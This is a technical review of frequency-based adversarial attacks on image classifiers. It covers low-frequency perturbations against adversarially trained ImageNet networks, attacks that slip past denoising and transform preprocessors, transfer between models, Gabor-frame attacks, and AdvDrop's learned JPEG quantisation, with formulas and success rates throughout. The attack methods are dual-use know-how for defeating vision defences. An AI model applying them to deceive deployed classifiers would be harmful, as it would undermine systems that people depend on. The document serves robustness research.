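The model makes a mistake once the loss rises by more than 4. At the starting point, strengthening either pattern raises the loss, and the fine pattern raises it faster. A single unrestricted step therefore sets both strengths to 1, which changes the loss by 5 + 10 − 20 = −5, so the attack fails. An attacker confined to the smooth pattern sets $b = 1$, raises the loss by 5 and succeeds. But an unrestricted attacker who takes steps of 0.25 reaches the best combination, $b = 1$ and a fine-pattern strength of $a = 0.25$, which raises the loss by 6.25, more than the smooth attack does.

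The curved term in $a$ represents gradient masking, which Tramèr and colleagues had found in models trained on single-step attacks against themselves. Their ensemble method was meant to prevent it, but Sharma and colleagues' figures suggest that some remained. One unrestricted step using the defended network's own gradients succeeded on 11% of images, while one computed on three undefended networks and transferred to the defended one succeeded on 12%. An attacker who has the target's gradients should do far better than one who lacks them, so the gradients must have been a poor guide to effective perturbations. With the low mask, the white-box success rate rose to 43%, well above that of any single-step transfer attack.

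Sharma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that once the unrestricted attack has enough steps to succeed consistently, the mask can only limit the attacker, and they describe low-frequency attacks as more efficient per step. RBC Borealis, where they did the work, adds in its summary that an attacker can solve the maximisation only approximately. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the search missed a perturbation that would have worked.

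### Does the masked perturbation stay within the budget?

The subset argument holds only if the low-frequency perturbations lie within $S$. Sharma and colleagues don't describe a step that brings the perturbation back within the budget after the final masking. Removing high frequencies can increase the change at some pixels, because the high-frequency components had partly cancelled the low-frequency ones there.

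Take a row of eight pixels in which the attacker adds 16 to the first four and subtracts 16 from the last four. Keeping only the four lowest of its eight cosines gives roughly

$$(14.1,\; 18.5,\; 18.5,\; 8.0,\; -8.0,\; -18.5,\; -18.5,\; -14.1).$$

The largest change has risen from 16 to 18.5, about 15% over the limit, although the l2 norm has fallen by 4%. In two dimensions, the increases along each axis can multiply, which would bring the largest change to about 21 near the corner of a square patch.

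The comparison is thus slightly unfair to the unrestricted attack under the l-infinity norm, but the excess is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The NASNet perturbations went through the same masking, and the low-frequency attack gained nothing there. The middle, high and random masks can cause a similar excess, and they performed worse. Still, the lower bounds of 43% and 56% are strictly valid only for a budget somewhat larger than the stated one. The l-infinity norm is also a poor measure of visibility, and Sharma and colleagues found these smooth perturbations perceptible at 16/255.

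### Attacks through an unknown preprocessor

Each of the four best competition defences cleaned the image with a preprocessor and passed it to a group of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the single ensemble-trained network instead, so their results apply to the preprocessors and not the complete entries. They computed the perturbations on the network alone, which simulates an attacker who knows the classifier but not the preprocessor.

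This assumption was realistic for the competitions because few groups could afford to train an ImageNet model adversarially, so attackers could guess which network the defenders would use. Sharma and colleagues think this explains why an attack that blurred its gradients won the 2018 contest.

The success rates after ten steps were as follows, again with $n = 128$.

| Preprocessor | Untargeted, unrestricted | Untargeted, low-frequency | Targeted, unrestricted | Targeted, low-frequency |
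|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 42% | 56% |
| Trained denoiser | 33% | 94% | 0% | 56% |
| Random resizing and padding | 38% | 77% | 0.1% | 6.1% |
| Shear, shift, zoom and rotation | 41% | 75% | 0% | 4.7% |
| Median smoothing | 46% | 91% | 0% | 33% |

The winning entry used a denoiser trained to make a classifier's outputs on the cleaned image match those on the original photograph. This denoiser cut the success of the unrestricted attack by almost two thirds but had no measurable effect on the low-frequency attack, even when the attacker had to make the classifier output one particular label out of 1,000.

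Low-frequency perturbations passed through the denoiser easily, so the unrestricted perturbations that it stopped must have depended largely on finer components. The adversarially trained network was therefore still easy to fool with fine patterns if the attacker took ten steps and nothing removed the patterns first.

Two of the preprocessing defences, which move or distort the image, weakened low-frequency attacks. Random resizing and padding lowered the success rate of the targeted attack from 56% to 6.1%, and a combination of shear, shift, zoom and rotation lowered it to 4.7%. Both also lowered the success rate of the untargeted attack by 17 to 19 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues' description of the preprocessors as "not effective (at all)" against low-frequency perturbations is therefore too strong for these two, though it is right for the denoiser. Moving or distorting the image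 changes where the perturbation falls on the network's input, which can disrupt a precisely placed pattern whether it is smooth or grainy. Denoising and smoothing depend much more on the pattern being fine.

In one case, median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, made the network more vulnerable. It raised the success rate of the unrestricted single-step attack from 11% to 29% of images. The network may have learned during training to resist typical single-step perturbations, and smoothing may have altered them enough to make that training less effective.

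The attacker did not compute gradients through the preprocessor in any of these tests. An unrestricted attacker who did so might have done considerably better than 33% against the denoiser, since the low-frequency results show that damaging perturbations exist for almost every image. The low mask made up for not knowing the defence by keeping the attack out of components that the denoiser would remove.

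### Transfer between models

For transfer attacks, Sharma and colleagues computed perturbations on four sources: an ordinary Inception v3 network, a group of three undefended networks, an adversarially trained Inception v3, and a group of three adversarially trained networks. The table gives the success rates of ten-step untargeted attacks.

| Source | NASNet, unrestricted | NASNet, low-frequency | Defended, unrestricted | Defended, low-frequency |
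|---|---|---|---|---|
| One undefended network | 30% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Three undefended networks | 70% | 65% | 18% | 46% |
| One adversarially trained network | 7.9% | 39% | 7.8% | 37% |
| Three adversarially trained networks | 19% | 62% | 13% | 60% |

The low-frequency mask slightly reduced the success rate of attacks between undefended models, but at least doubled it against the adversarially trained network, whatever the source. Putting a preprocessor in front of that network made little further difference, and low-frequency perturbations from the three adversarially trained networks still succeeded on 54–60% of images. Across all 20 combinations of a source with the defended network or one of its four preprocessed versions, the mask raised the average success rate from about 13% to 39%.

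The low mask also helped a great deal against NASNet, which has no defence, when the source was adversarially trained. Success rose from 7.9% to 39% with one such source and from 19% to 62% with three. Since NASNet has no defence whose gaps could explain this, the unrestricted perturbations must have relied on peculiarities of the source that NASNet did not share. Extra steps made this worse, with success from the single adversarially trained source falling from 13% after one step to 7.9% after ten. Tramèr and colleagues had already found that their early adversarially trained models made poor substitutes for a target, and the low mask largely overcomes this problem.

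The subset argument is weaker for transfer attacks. Some unrestricted perturbation must do at least as well against the target as any smooth one, but the attacker cannot search for it directly without the target's gradients. A better search on the source model may not help, and can make the attack less effective against the target, as the extra steps did here. A low-frequency mask therefore helps a transfer attacker in a way that it doesn't help a well-equipped white-box attacker.

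Sharma and colleagues describe the defended models as roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones. The transfer results support this only when the perturbations come from adversarially trained models, in which case they succeeded on 62% of images against NASNet and 60% against the defended network. The defended network was trained similarly to those source models, which probably makes the attack on it more effective. Low-frequency perturbations from three undefended networks succeeded on 65% of images against NASNet and 46% against the defended network, a relative reduction of 29%. With unrestricted perturbations, the reduction was 74%. Adversarial training therefore gave some protection against low-frequency perturbations from undefended models, but much less than against the unrestricted perturbations used in the usual tests.

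Targeted attacks still rarely transferred. The best low-frequency attack made the defended network predict the attacker's chosen label on 5% of images, and NASNet on 10%.

### A PGD-trained model on CIFAR-10

The results were different for the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD. Sharma and colleagues attacked it on 1,000 test images, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so $n = 32$ keeps every component.

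| $n$ | Share of components | White-box | Transfer from an adversarially trained model | Transfer from an undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

The source models had the same architecture as the target. Transfer from undefended models barely raised the target's error above its clean rate of 12.9% at any setting. The white-box rate fell each time the band became narrower, as the subset argument predicts for an attack that already searches well. If these rates include images that the network already gets wrong, as the 14.4% suggests, the full attack added about 42 percentage points to the error, and an attack limited to 16 low-frequency components per colour channel still added nearly 14.

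Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference from ImageNet to image size. In their view, CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a varied frequency spectrum, so low-frequency attacks are a problem only for large natural images. But the CIFAR-10 network was trained on multi-step attacks and the ImageNet network on single-step ones, so either image size or training could be responsible.

In the ten-step white-box attacks, the mask lowered success on both datasets. On ImageNet, success fell from 96% to 94%, though the unrestricted attack had left almost no room for improvement. The main conflict is in transfer from adversarially trained models, where restricting the frequencies helped greatly on ImageNet but hurt on CIFAR-10. Perturbations computed on a PGD-trained network evidently transferred well enough without a mask. Testing PGD-trained ImageNet models would separate the effect of image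 size from that of training method, but Sharma and colleagues did not test any.

### How ensemble adversarial training held up

Ensemble adversarial training was mainly a defence against transfer attacks. The strongest transfer attack that Tramèr and colleagues tried raised this network's error by only about seven percentage points. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, transfer attacks with no frequency restriction succeeded no more than 18% of the time, but low-frequency perturbations raised the rate to 46% when made on undefended models and 60% when made on adversarially trained ones. The two papers use different images and count errors differently, but the gap is large enough to undermine most of the original claim of robustness to transfer attacks. In a later revision of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that more elaborate transfer attacks had reduced their models' accuracy.

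There was never much reason to expect the defence to stop white-box attackers, and a 96% attack success rate after ten steps means it gave almost no protection against them. The network seemed to resist single-step attacks largely because of how those attacks search for adversarial examples.

Sharma and colleagues do not establish why the network remained so vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Smooth perturbations might be inherently harder to defend against, or the attacks used in training might rarely have produced any. The second explanation is plausible for this network because ordinary gradient attacks mostly produce grainy patterns. Training a network on smooth perturbations could have tested this explanation, but the experiments did not include one.

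## What have tests of more strongly trained models found?

The ImageNet network that Sharma and colleagues attacked was trained only on single-step attacks. Multi-step PGD training produces more robust models, and several groups have tested how these models respond at different frequencies, mostly using the small images of CIFAR-10. On those images, PGD training greatly reduces sensitivity to fine noise but gives little or no protection at the very lowest frequencies. Attacks that still succeed against these models rely more on low and middle frequencies than attacks on ordinary models do. On larger images, low and middle frequencies already mattered most before adversarial training, and the training made models more robust at all frequencies.

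### Three measurements that can disagree

These findings come from three kinds of test. Some researchers add random noise from one frequency band and count the model's mistakes. Others run an attack without restricting its frequencies and record which ones its perturbations contain. Others confine the attack to one band and measure its success rate, which is the most direct test of a low-frequency attack.

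The three measurements can give different answers for the same model. For example, a model's loss might change by the inner product of the perturbation and a fixed gradient. The low-frequency part of the gradient has length 3 and lies in a band of 9 dimensions, and the high-frequency part has length 4 and lies in a band of 900 dimensions. For perturbations of length 1, the measurements are as follows.

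| Measurement | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in loss from random noise in the band | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| Share of energy in the best unrestricted perturbation | 36% | 64% |
| Change in loss from the best attack confined to the band | 3 | 4 |

Random high-frequency noise lies mostly along directions that do not affect the loss, so low-frequency noise does over seven times as much damage. An attacker who knows the gradient would still do more damage with high-frequency changes, so a noise test can be a poor guide to how well an optimised attack will work.

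### Random noise in one band

The best-known noise test is the Fourier heat map of Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. For each frequency $(i,j)$ they built a wave pattern $U_{i,j}$ with an l2 norm of 1 and tested the model on

$$X + r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $r$ is randomly +1 or −1 and $v$ sets the strength. The map shows the error rate at every frequency.

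In a comparison on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on images with added Gaussian noise and an adversarially trained network both withstood high-frequency waves far better, but did slightly worse than the ordinary network at the lowest frequencies.

These waves were much stronger than a typical adversarial perturbation. Their l2 norm was 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. This equals a typical change of about 32/255 per pixel value if the norm applies to each colour channel separately, or 18/255 if it covers all three together. The usual attack budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255.

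Yin and colleagues also tested random mixtures of waves, scaled to an l2 norm of 8 in each channel. When the noise came from the 3 × 3 block of Fourier components around the lowest frequency, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the two specially trained networks. That block contains only the constant pattern and waves that cross the image once, and the typical change was a quarter of the brightness range, so the result applies more to strong tints and uneven lighting than to faint attacks. With high-frequency noise, the specially trained networks did far better than the ordinary one.

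The ImageNet heat maps showed the same trade-off for training with Gaussian noise, but they did not include an adversarially trained network. Liu and colleagues later tested one on ImageNet and found that it was most sensitive to low frequencies, but the undefended models were too, so this pattern isn't specific to adversarial training.

### Fog and contrast

Yin and colleagues used a standard set of altered CIFAR-10 images to link the heat maps to everyday image corruptions. The accuracies below are averages over five severity levels.

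| CIFAR-10 images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

Both special kinds of training helped greatly against shot noise and glass blur, which mainly alter fine detail, but lowered accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast, which mainly alter low frequencies.

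For adversarial training, however, the contrast result mostly reflects lower accuracy on clean images. Reducing contrast lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 10.3 percentage points from that baseline, and the ordinary network's by 14.0. Fog is better evidence of a weakness, since it lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 14.6 points and the ordinary network's by only 6.3. Yin and colleagues also cite earlier measurements by Ford and others, in which adversarial training reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%. The effect of contrast evidently varies with the model and the severity.

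Fog and reduced contrast are not simply low-frequency noise. Lowering the contrast weakens every component of a photograph except its average brightness by the same proportion, including fine texture. The change's energy is mostly low-frequency only because the photograph's is. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A model's response to fog is therefore an unreliable guide to its response to other low-frequency changes, including attacks.

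### A later noise test and a module based on it

*Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) tested networks with random noise passed through a low-pass filter, gradually raising the cutoff to admit higher frequencies. An ordinary network lost accuracy at an increasing rate as the cutoff rose. PGD training greatly reduced this loss but barely changed robustness to very low-frequency noise.

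Part of this pattern may come from the strength of the noise. Yin and colleagues rescaled their noise to a fixed norm after filtering, whereas Bu and colleagues' formula has no such step. Without rescaling, a filter that keeps one sixty-fourth of the components of random noise reduces its l2 norm to about an eighth of its original value. If the remaining noise is too weak to harm even an ordinary network, PGD training can't improve much. In both tests, most of the benefit of PGD training was still at high frequencies. Yin and colleagues used much stronger noise, which may explain why only their test showed the trained network doing clearly worse than an ordinary one at the lowest frequencies.

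Bu and colleagues also designed a module that makes a network favour low frequencies internally. It acts on the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and leaves the input image alone. The module splits a feature map $z$ into a low-frequency part $z_{\text{low}}$ and the remainder, and outputs

$$\alpha\, z_{\text{low}} + (1-\alpha)(z - z_{\text{low}}).$$

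The network learns a separate weight $\alpha$, between 0.5 and 1, for each channel of the feature map. In a large network trained on CIFAR-10, the average weight rose from 0.69 in the first stage of layers to 0.77 in the third, so the deeper layers weighted low frequencies more heavily.

Bu and colleagues added the module to a PGD-trained ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, rose from 47.4% to 49.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at 160 × 160 pixels, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.3% to 60.5% with almost no loss on clean images.

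The preference for low frequencies may account for less than half of such gains. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the module halves every feature, so it favours no frequency. On CIFAR-10, that version still reached 53.9% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 54.8% for the version with learned weights. In the noise test, the module further improved robustness to high-frequency noise but again made little difference at very low frequencies.

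### Which frequencies unrestricted attacks use

Yin and colleagues also ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 networks and averaged the Fourier spectra of the successful perturbations. Perturbations of the ordinary network had roughly equal strength at all frequencies, so they contained a lot of fine noise compared with a photograph, whose energy lies mostly at low frequencies. Perturbations of the adversarially trained network had a spectrum much closer to a photograph's. Yin and colleagues caution that such a spectrum depends on how the attacker searches, so it describes the perturbations that PGD finds, not every perturbation that works.

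The shift towards low frequencies depended on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues attacked networks with PGD and took the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the perturbation. They averaged the DCT of this gradient over many images to find the frequencies to which the score responds most strongly. On CIFAR-10, these were mostly high for ordinary networks and lower for adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, they were already low to middle for ordinary networks, and adversarial training only concentrated them further.

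Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet photographs, trained new networks on them and saw similar behaviour. This suggests that the difference between datasets, which Sharma and colleagues attributed to image size, depends more on the content of the images. Maiya and colleagues also deleted 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during ordinary training. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet, so the ImageNet network depended far more on low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) also finds that a model's most sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, as well as on the training method and architecture.

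### Which parts of a perturbation do the damage

Some parts of a perturbation can contribute little to the mistake, so Chen and colleagues, who ran the filtering tests on ordinary networks described earlier, also tested which parts of a finished perturbation harm a robust model. They trained ResNet-18 and a wider residual network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

One experiment repeated the filtering test on the robust networks. As the finer parts of the perturbation were added back, their accuracy settled at its level under the full attack without a sharp fall, whereas the accuracy of ordinary convolutional networks had peaked and then collapsed. A blurring step would therefore probably add little protection to a PGD-trained model, because the fine components it removes cause less of the damage.

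Filtering also removes detail from the photograph itself, which can cause mistakes of its own. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by swapping components between the clean and attacked images. Let $F$ be the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{L}_B$ a mask that keeps frequencies below a cutoff. Taking the low frequencies from the attacked image $x+\delta$ and the high ones from the clean image $x$ gives

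$$F^{-1}\big(\mathcal{L}_B \odot F(x+\delta) + (1-\mathcal{L}_B)\odot F(x)\big) = x + F^{-1}\big(\mathcal{L}_B \odot F(\delta)\big).$$

Replacing the high frequencies of an attacked image with those of the original photograph leaves the photograph plus only the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Replacing the low frequencies instead leaves only the high-frequency part. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the drop in accuracy for the ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies caused most of it for the robust version.

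Chen and colleagues also report that attacked images differ from clean ones mainly at high frequencies, even when the target is a robust model. This is consistent with the swapping result because they compared the logarithms of the two images' amplitudes, which measures relative change. If a photograph has an amplitude of 100 at a low frequency and 1 at a high one, a perturbation with an amplitude of 1 at both changes the low-frequency amplitude by at most 1% but can double the high-frequency one.

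Both experiments used perturbations from an unrestricted attack. If the low-frequency part of such a perturbation causes many errors, an attack designed for low frequencies should cause at least as many within the same perturbation budget. But a dedicated attack might still succeed when that part causes few errors, because the unrestricted attack was not optimized to make each frequency band effective by itself.

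Architecture matters too, at least without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies lowered the accuracy of ordinary vision transformers by 10 to 20 percentage points, while low frequencies alone made almost no difference to ordinary convolutional networks. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, 2024) also finds that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on low frequencies and on phase (the position of a wave's crests), which can make them more vulnerable to attacks on selected frequencies. Chen and colleagues' robust models were all convolutional, so their results don't show whether PGD training has the same effect on transformers.

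### Attacks confined to one band

Maiya and colleagues went beyond gradients and attacked networks at one frequency at a time. At each step, they masked all but the chosen frequency in the gradient and kept only the sign at each pixel:

$$\delta_f = \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\mathrm{IDCT}(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(\nabla_x L))\big).$$

Here $M$ is the frequency mask and $\alpha$ is the step size. The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet models were trained with PGD. For ImageNet, the training method was "free" adversarial training, which takes less computation because it uses each gradient to update both the perturbation and the network's weights.

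On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the ordinary model and low-frequency attacks worked best against the adversarially trained one. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum but left the ranking of frequencies much the same. This differs from the single-step results of Sharma and colleagues, in which the defended ImageNet network was about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as an undefended one. The newer models were trained more strongly, but they were also attacked with a smaller budget (4/255 instead of 16/255), so the difference cannot be attributed to training alone.

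The CIFAR-10 result is also consistent with what Sharma and colleagues found for PGD training, where their attack weakened as they narrowed it to lower frequencies. They compared low bands of different widths, whereas Maiya and colleagues compared individual frequencies. A low frequency can be the best single choice even though an attacker does better with access to all frequencies.

The sign function in the formula makes the separation between the bands imperfect, because it turns a smooth wave into one with hard edges. For a slowly varying cosine, about 81% of the energy stays at the intended frequency, or about 66% if the pattern varies both horizontally and vertically. The rest goes into other frequencies, mostly higher ones. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this leakage and note that their l2 attacks, which do not use the sign function, stay within the band.

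Maiya and colleagues number the 64 patterns of an 8 × 8 DCT block in a zigzag from coarse to fine, and call roughly the first half low-frequency. That half includes pattern 28, the finest purely horizontal variation in the block, which has seven half-waves across eight pixels. By contrast, Guo and colleagues' low-frequency noise at $r = 1/8$ contained no half-wave shorter than about eight pixels. The tests on individual frequencies are therefore more informative about smooth attacks than the tests on the broad "low" band.

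In *LEA2*, Qian, He and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary models, fully adversarially trained models and "weakly robust" models, whose adversarial training used a smaller budget and stopped early. They report that the three types are vulnerable in different frequency regions. Their attack is designed to cover all three, and its perturbations spread over the whole spectrum.

Qian and colleagues' *Appendix for LEA2* gives success rates for several attacks, including the low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues, on robust models for ImageNet-30, a subset of ImageNet. One of these models used ordinary adversarial training and another used TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stable predictions under attack.

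| Transfer attack | Adversarially trained model | TRADES model |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.9% | 32.8% |
| Low-frequency attack | 42.0% | 33.2% |
| LEA2, all regions | 60.0% | 39.8% |

Restricting the attack to low frequencies lowered its success rate on one model and made almost no difference on the other. The full-spectrum attack had the highest success rate on both. The robust ImageNet-30 models that Qian and colleagues list misclassify about 16–20% of clean images, which may account for part of the attacks' success rates. Even so, the results don't show the large low-frequency advantage that Sharma and colleagues found in transfer attacks on the older ImageNet network.

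Neither study compares low, middle and high frequency bands of equal size on a model trained with multi-step PGD on all of ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues used the training method that needs less compute for ImageNet, and Qian and colleagues used only a subset of its classes.

### Gabor attacks on recent robust models

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent defences from RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models. The models include convolutional networks and transformers, and some combine adversarial training with further measures. The paper's attack uses frequency information but does not confine the perturbation to a frequency band.

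It relies on Gabor patterns, which are waves multiplied by a window that fades towards its edges, so that each has a position as well as a frequency. A Gabor frame is a collection of such patterns that overlap and outnumber the pixels. The attacker measures how strongly the perturbation matches each pattern $\psi_i$ and limits the weighted sum of the squared matches:

$$\sum_i d_i\,|\langle \psi_i, \delta\rangle|^2 = \delta^{\mathsf T} M \delta \le \varepsilon_G^2.$$

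The weight $d_i$ is smaller for a pattern that overlaps heavily with the others, which keeps redundant patterns from dominating the sum. The matrix $M$ collects the weights and patterns. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in many dimensions. The attacker can use any frequency, but can make large changes only in directions where the sum grows slowly.

The search resembles PGD. Each step follows the gradient after multiplication by the inverse of $M$, which favours the directions that use up little of the budget. If the perturbation leaves the ellipsoid, the attacker replaces it with the nearest point inside,

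$$(I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}\delta,$$

and chooses $\lambda$ so that the result lies exactly on the boundary. This formula shrinks the perturbation most in the directions that use the most budget.

Kouni and colleagues compared their Gabor attack with AutoAttack and with a version of PGD that masks Fourier components. When they created the perturbations on the same model they attacked, the Gabor attack had almost the same success rate as AutoAttack. The large differences appeared when they transferred perturbations from one robust model to another.

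| Robust models and baseline budget | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Fourier PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The figures are averages over pairs of different source and target models.

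Whether this is a fair comparison depends on the budgets. The baselines obey an l-infinity limit $\varepsilon$, so their allowed perturbations form a cube. Kouni and colleagues chose the size of the ellipsoid to give it the same volume as the cube. With $n$ dimensions, this requires

$$\varepsilon_G = \varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\;(\pi n \det M)^{1/(2n)}.$$

If $M$ were the identity matrix, the ellipsoid would be a ball of radius about $0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. That is roughly half the l2 norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by $\varepsilon$, so the Gabor attack would have the smaller budget in l2 norm, though it could still change individual pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$.

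An elongated ellipsoid can permit much larger changes without a larger volume. In two dimensions, a square reaching from −1 to 1 along each axis has an area of 4. An ellipse reaching from −10 to 10 along one axis and from −0.127 to 0.127 along the other has about the same area, but an attacker who needs only the long direction can make a change ten times as large. With thousands of dimensions, an ellipsoid can have many long directions and many short ones. Regions of equal volume can therefore permit changes that differ in l-infinity norm, l2 norm and visibility.

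The results suggest that the two budgets are not equivalent. Doubling the budget raised AutoAttack's success rate on ImageNet by almost 11 percentage points but barely changed the Gabor attack's. On CIFAR-100, the Gabor attack did slightly worse with the larger budget. The smaller ellipsoid may already have allowed all the change the Gabor attack could use, or something else may have limited the attack, such as the step size or the clipping of pixels to valid brightness values.

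The frame settings raise a further doubt. For ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, Kouni and colleagues set the spacing between the frame's frequencies to 112. By their formula, this leaves only two waves along each axis, one constant and one that alternates from pixel to pixel, both under a window as wide as the image. A wave four pixels long almost cancels out against either of them, so it would use very little of the budget. Taken literally, the constraint would restrict the attacker least at middle frequencies, where the changes could be large. Yet in their examples, the attacked images scored higher than the baselines' on structural similarity, a measure of how well an image keeps its visible structure, so the perturbations may be smaller in practice than the formula allows.

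AutoAttack mainly tests a model under direct attack, and perturbations tuned closely to one model often transfer poorly, as Sharma and colleagues found when they used extra gradient steps. Attacks designed to transfer would be a harder baseline. The Gabor results are good evidence that robust models share weaknesses to perturbations outside the usual l-infinity cube, but they do not show that those weaknesses are at low frequencies.

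## How can removing detail from an image fool a classifier?

The attacks described so far all add a computed pattern to the photograph. *AdvDrop* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead coarsens detail already in the photograph. People can recognise a cartoon that has almost no texture, and Duan and colleagues wanted to know whether a small loss of detail would mislead a network. Their attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on more than 98% of images. The same network kept most of its accuracy when they simply deleted all the high frequencies, so the attack's success depends on choosing which detail to coarsen based on its effect on the classifier.

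### How AdvDrop works

JPEG compression rounds each of the 64 DCT coefficients of an 8 × 8 block to a multiple of its own step size, which is listed in a quantisation table. JPEG's usual tables have large steps for fine patterns because people rarely notice when those patterns are missing. In AdvDrop, the attacker uses the same procedure but chooses the table to mislead the classifier.

If $V$ is a block's grid of coefficients and $T$ the quantisation table, rounding gives

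$$R(V,T)_{p,q} = T_{p,q}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{V_{p,q}}{T_{p,q}}\right),$$

and the attacked image is $x' = \mathrm{IDCT}(R(\mathrm{DCT}(x), T))$. Every step size starts at 1, which leaves the image almost unchanged. The attacker then repeats the following:

1. Split the image into blocks, shift the pixel values so that they are centred on zero, and take the DCT.
2. Round the coefficients with the current table and convert them back into pixels.
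3. Run the classifier on the result and compute the gradient of the adversarial loss $\ell$ with respect to each step size.
4. Raise or lower each step size by 1, whichever reduces the loss, without moving more than a bound $b$ from the starting value.

The last step can be written as

$$T \leftarrow T - \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_T\, \ell), \qquad |T_{p,q} - 1| \le b.$$

In an untargeted attack, $\ell$ is the log-probability that the classifier gives the true class. In a targeted attack, it is minus the log-probability of the attacker's chosen class. Duan and colleagues print a plus sign in the update, but that would increase the loss they set out to minimise.

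The bound $b$ limits the step sizes, so it limits pixel changes only indirectly, unlike the pixel budget $\varepsilon$. Rounding moves a coefficient by at most half a step, and the DCT preserves energy, so the root-mean-square pixel change within a block cannot exceed half the largest step. That limit is about 10 brightness levels out of 255 with $b = 20$, and about 50 with $b = 100$. Actual changes are usually much smaller, because most coefficients in a photograph are already close to zero and rounding them to zero changes them little.

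### What rounding does to one coefficient

Suppose a coefficient has the value 37. The table shows how different step sizes change it.

| Step size | Rounded value | Change | Possible values from −200 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0 | 401 |
| 10 | 40 | +3 | 41 |
| 60 | 60 | +23 | 7 |
| 80 | 0 | −37 | 5 |

Rounding removes information in the sense that a larger step always leaves fewer possible values. With a step of 60, every coefficient between 30 and 90 becomes 60, and the original value can't be recovered. But the pattern a coefficient represents may become stronger. At the same step size, a coefficient of 37 rises to 60, which multiplies its energy by 2.6. Between step sizes of 37 and 74, the rounded coefficient equals the step, so it rises to twice its original value, then drops to zero once the step passes 74.

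Quantization therefore removes only the coefficients smaller than half the step. In a photograph these are mostly high-frequency, and Duan and colleagues find that AdvDrop removes more high-frequency than low-frequency information. Larger coefficients shift up or down. An attacker can partly control the direction of these shifts by choosing the step sizes, so the attack is more like an added perturbation than its name suggests.

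Even a true deletion can exceed the common l-infinity budget of 8/255. If the coefficient of 37 belongs to a pattern that varies in both directions, setting it to zero changes some pixels by about 9 levels, and it is only one of the 64 coefficients in its block.

### A smooth substitute for rounding

The attacker needs to know how a slightly larger rounding step would affect the loss, but differentiating through ordinary rounding gives a very misleading estimate. With a step of 1, a coefficient of 37 is represented as 37 × 1. Automatic differentiation treats the multiplier of 37 as fixed, so it predicts that a step of 2 would give 37 × 2 = 74, when the true result is 38.

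Duan and colleagues therefore use a smooth curve from Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Soft Quantization*, who designed it for training networks whose weights take only a few distinct values. For a coefficient $v$ and step size $T$, let $i$ be $v/T$ rounded down. The smooth version of rounding is

$$R_\alpha(v,T) = T\left[\,i + \tfrac12 + \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}\tanh\!\Big(\log\!\big(\tfrac{2}{\alpha}-1\big)\big(\tfrac{v}{T} - i - \tfrac12\big)\Big)\right].$$

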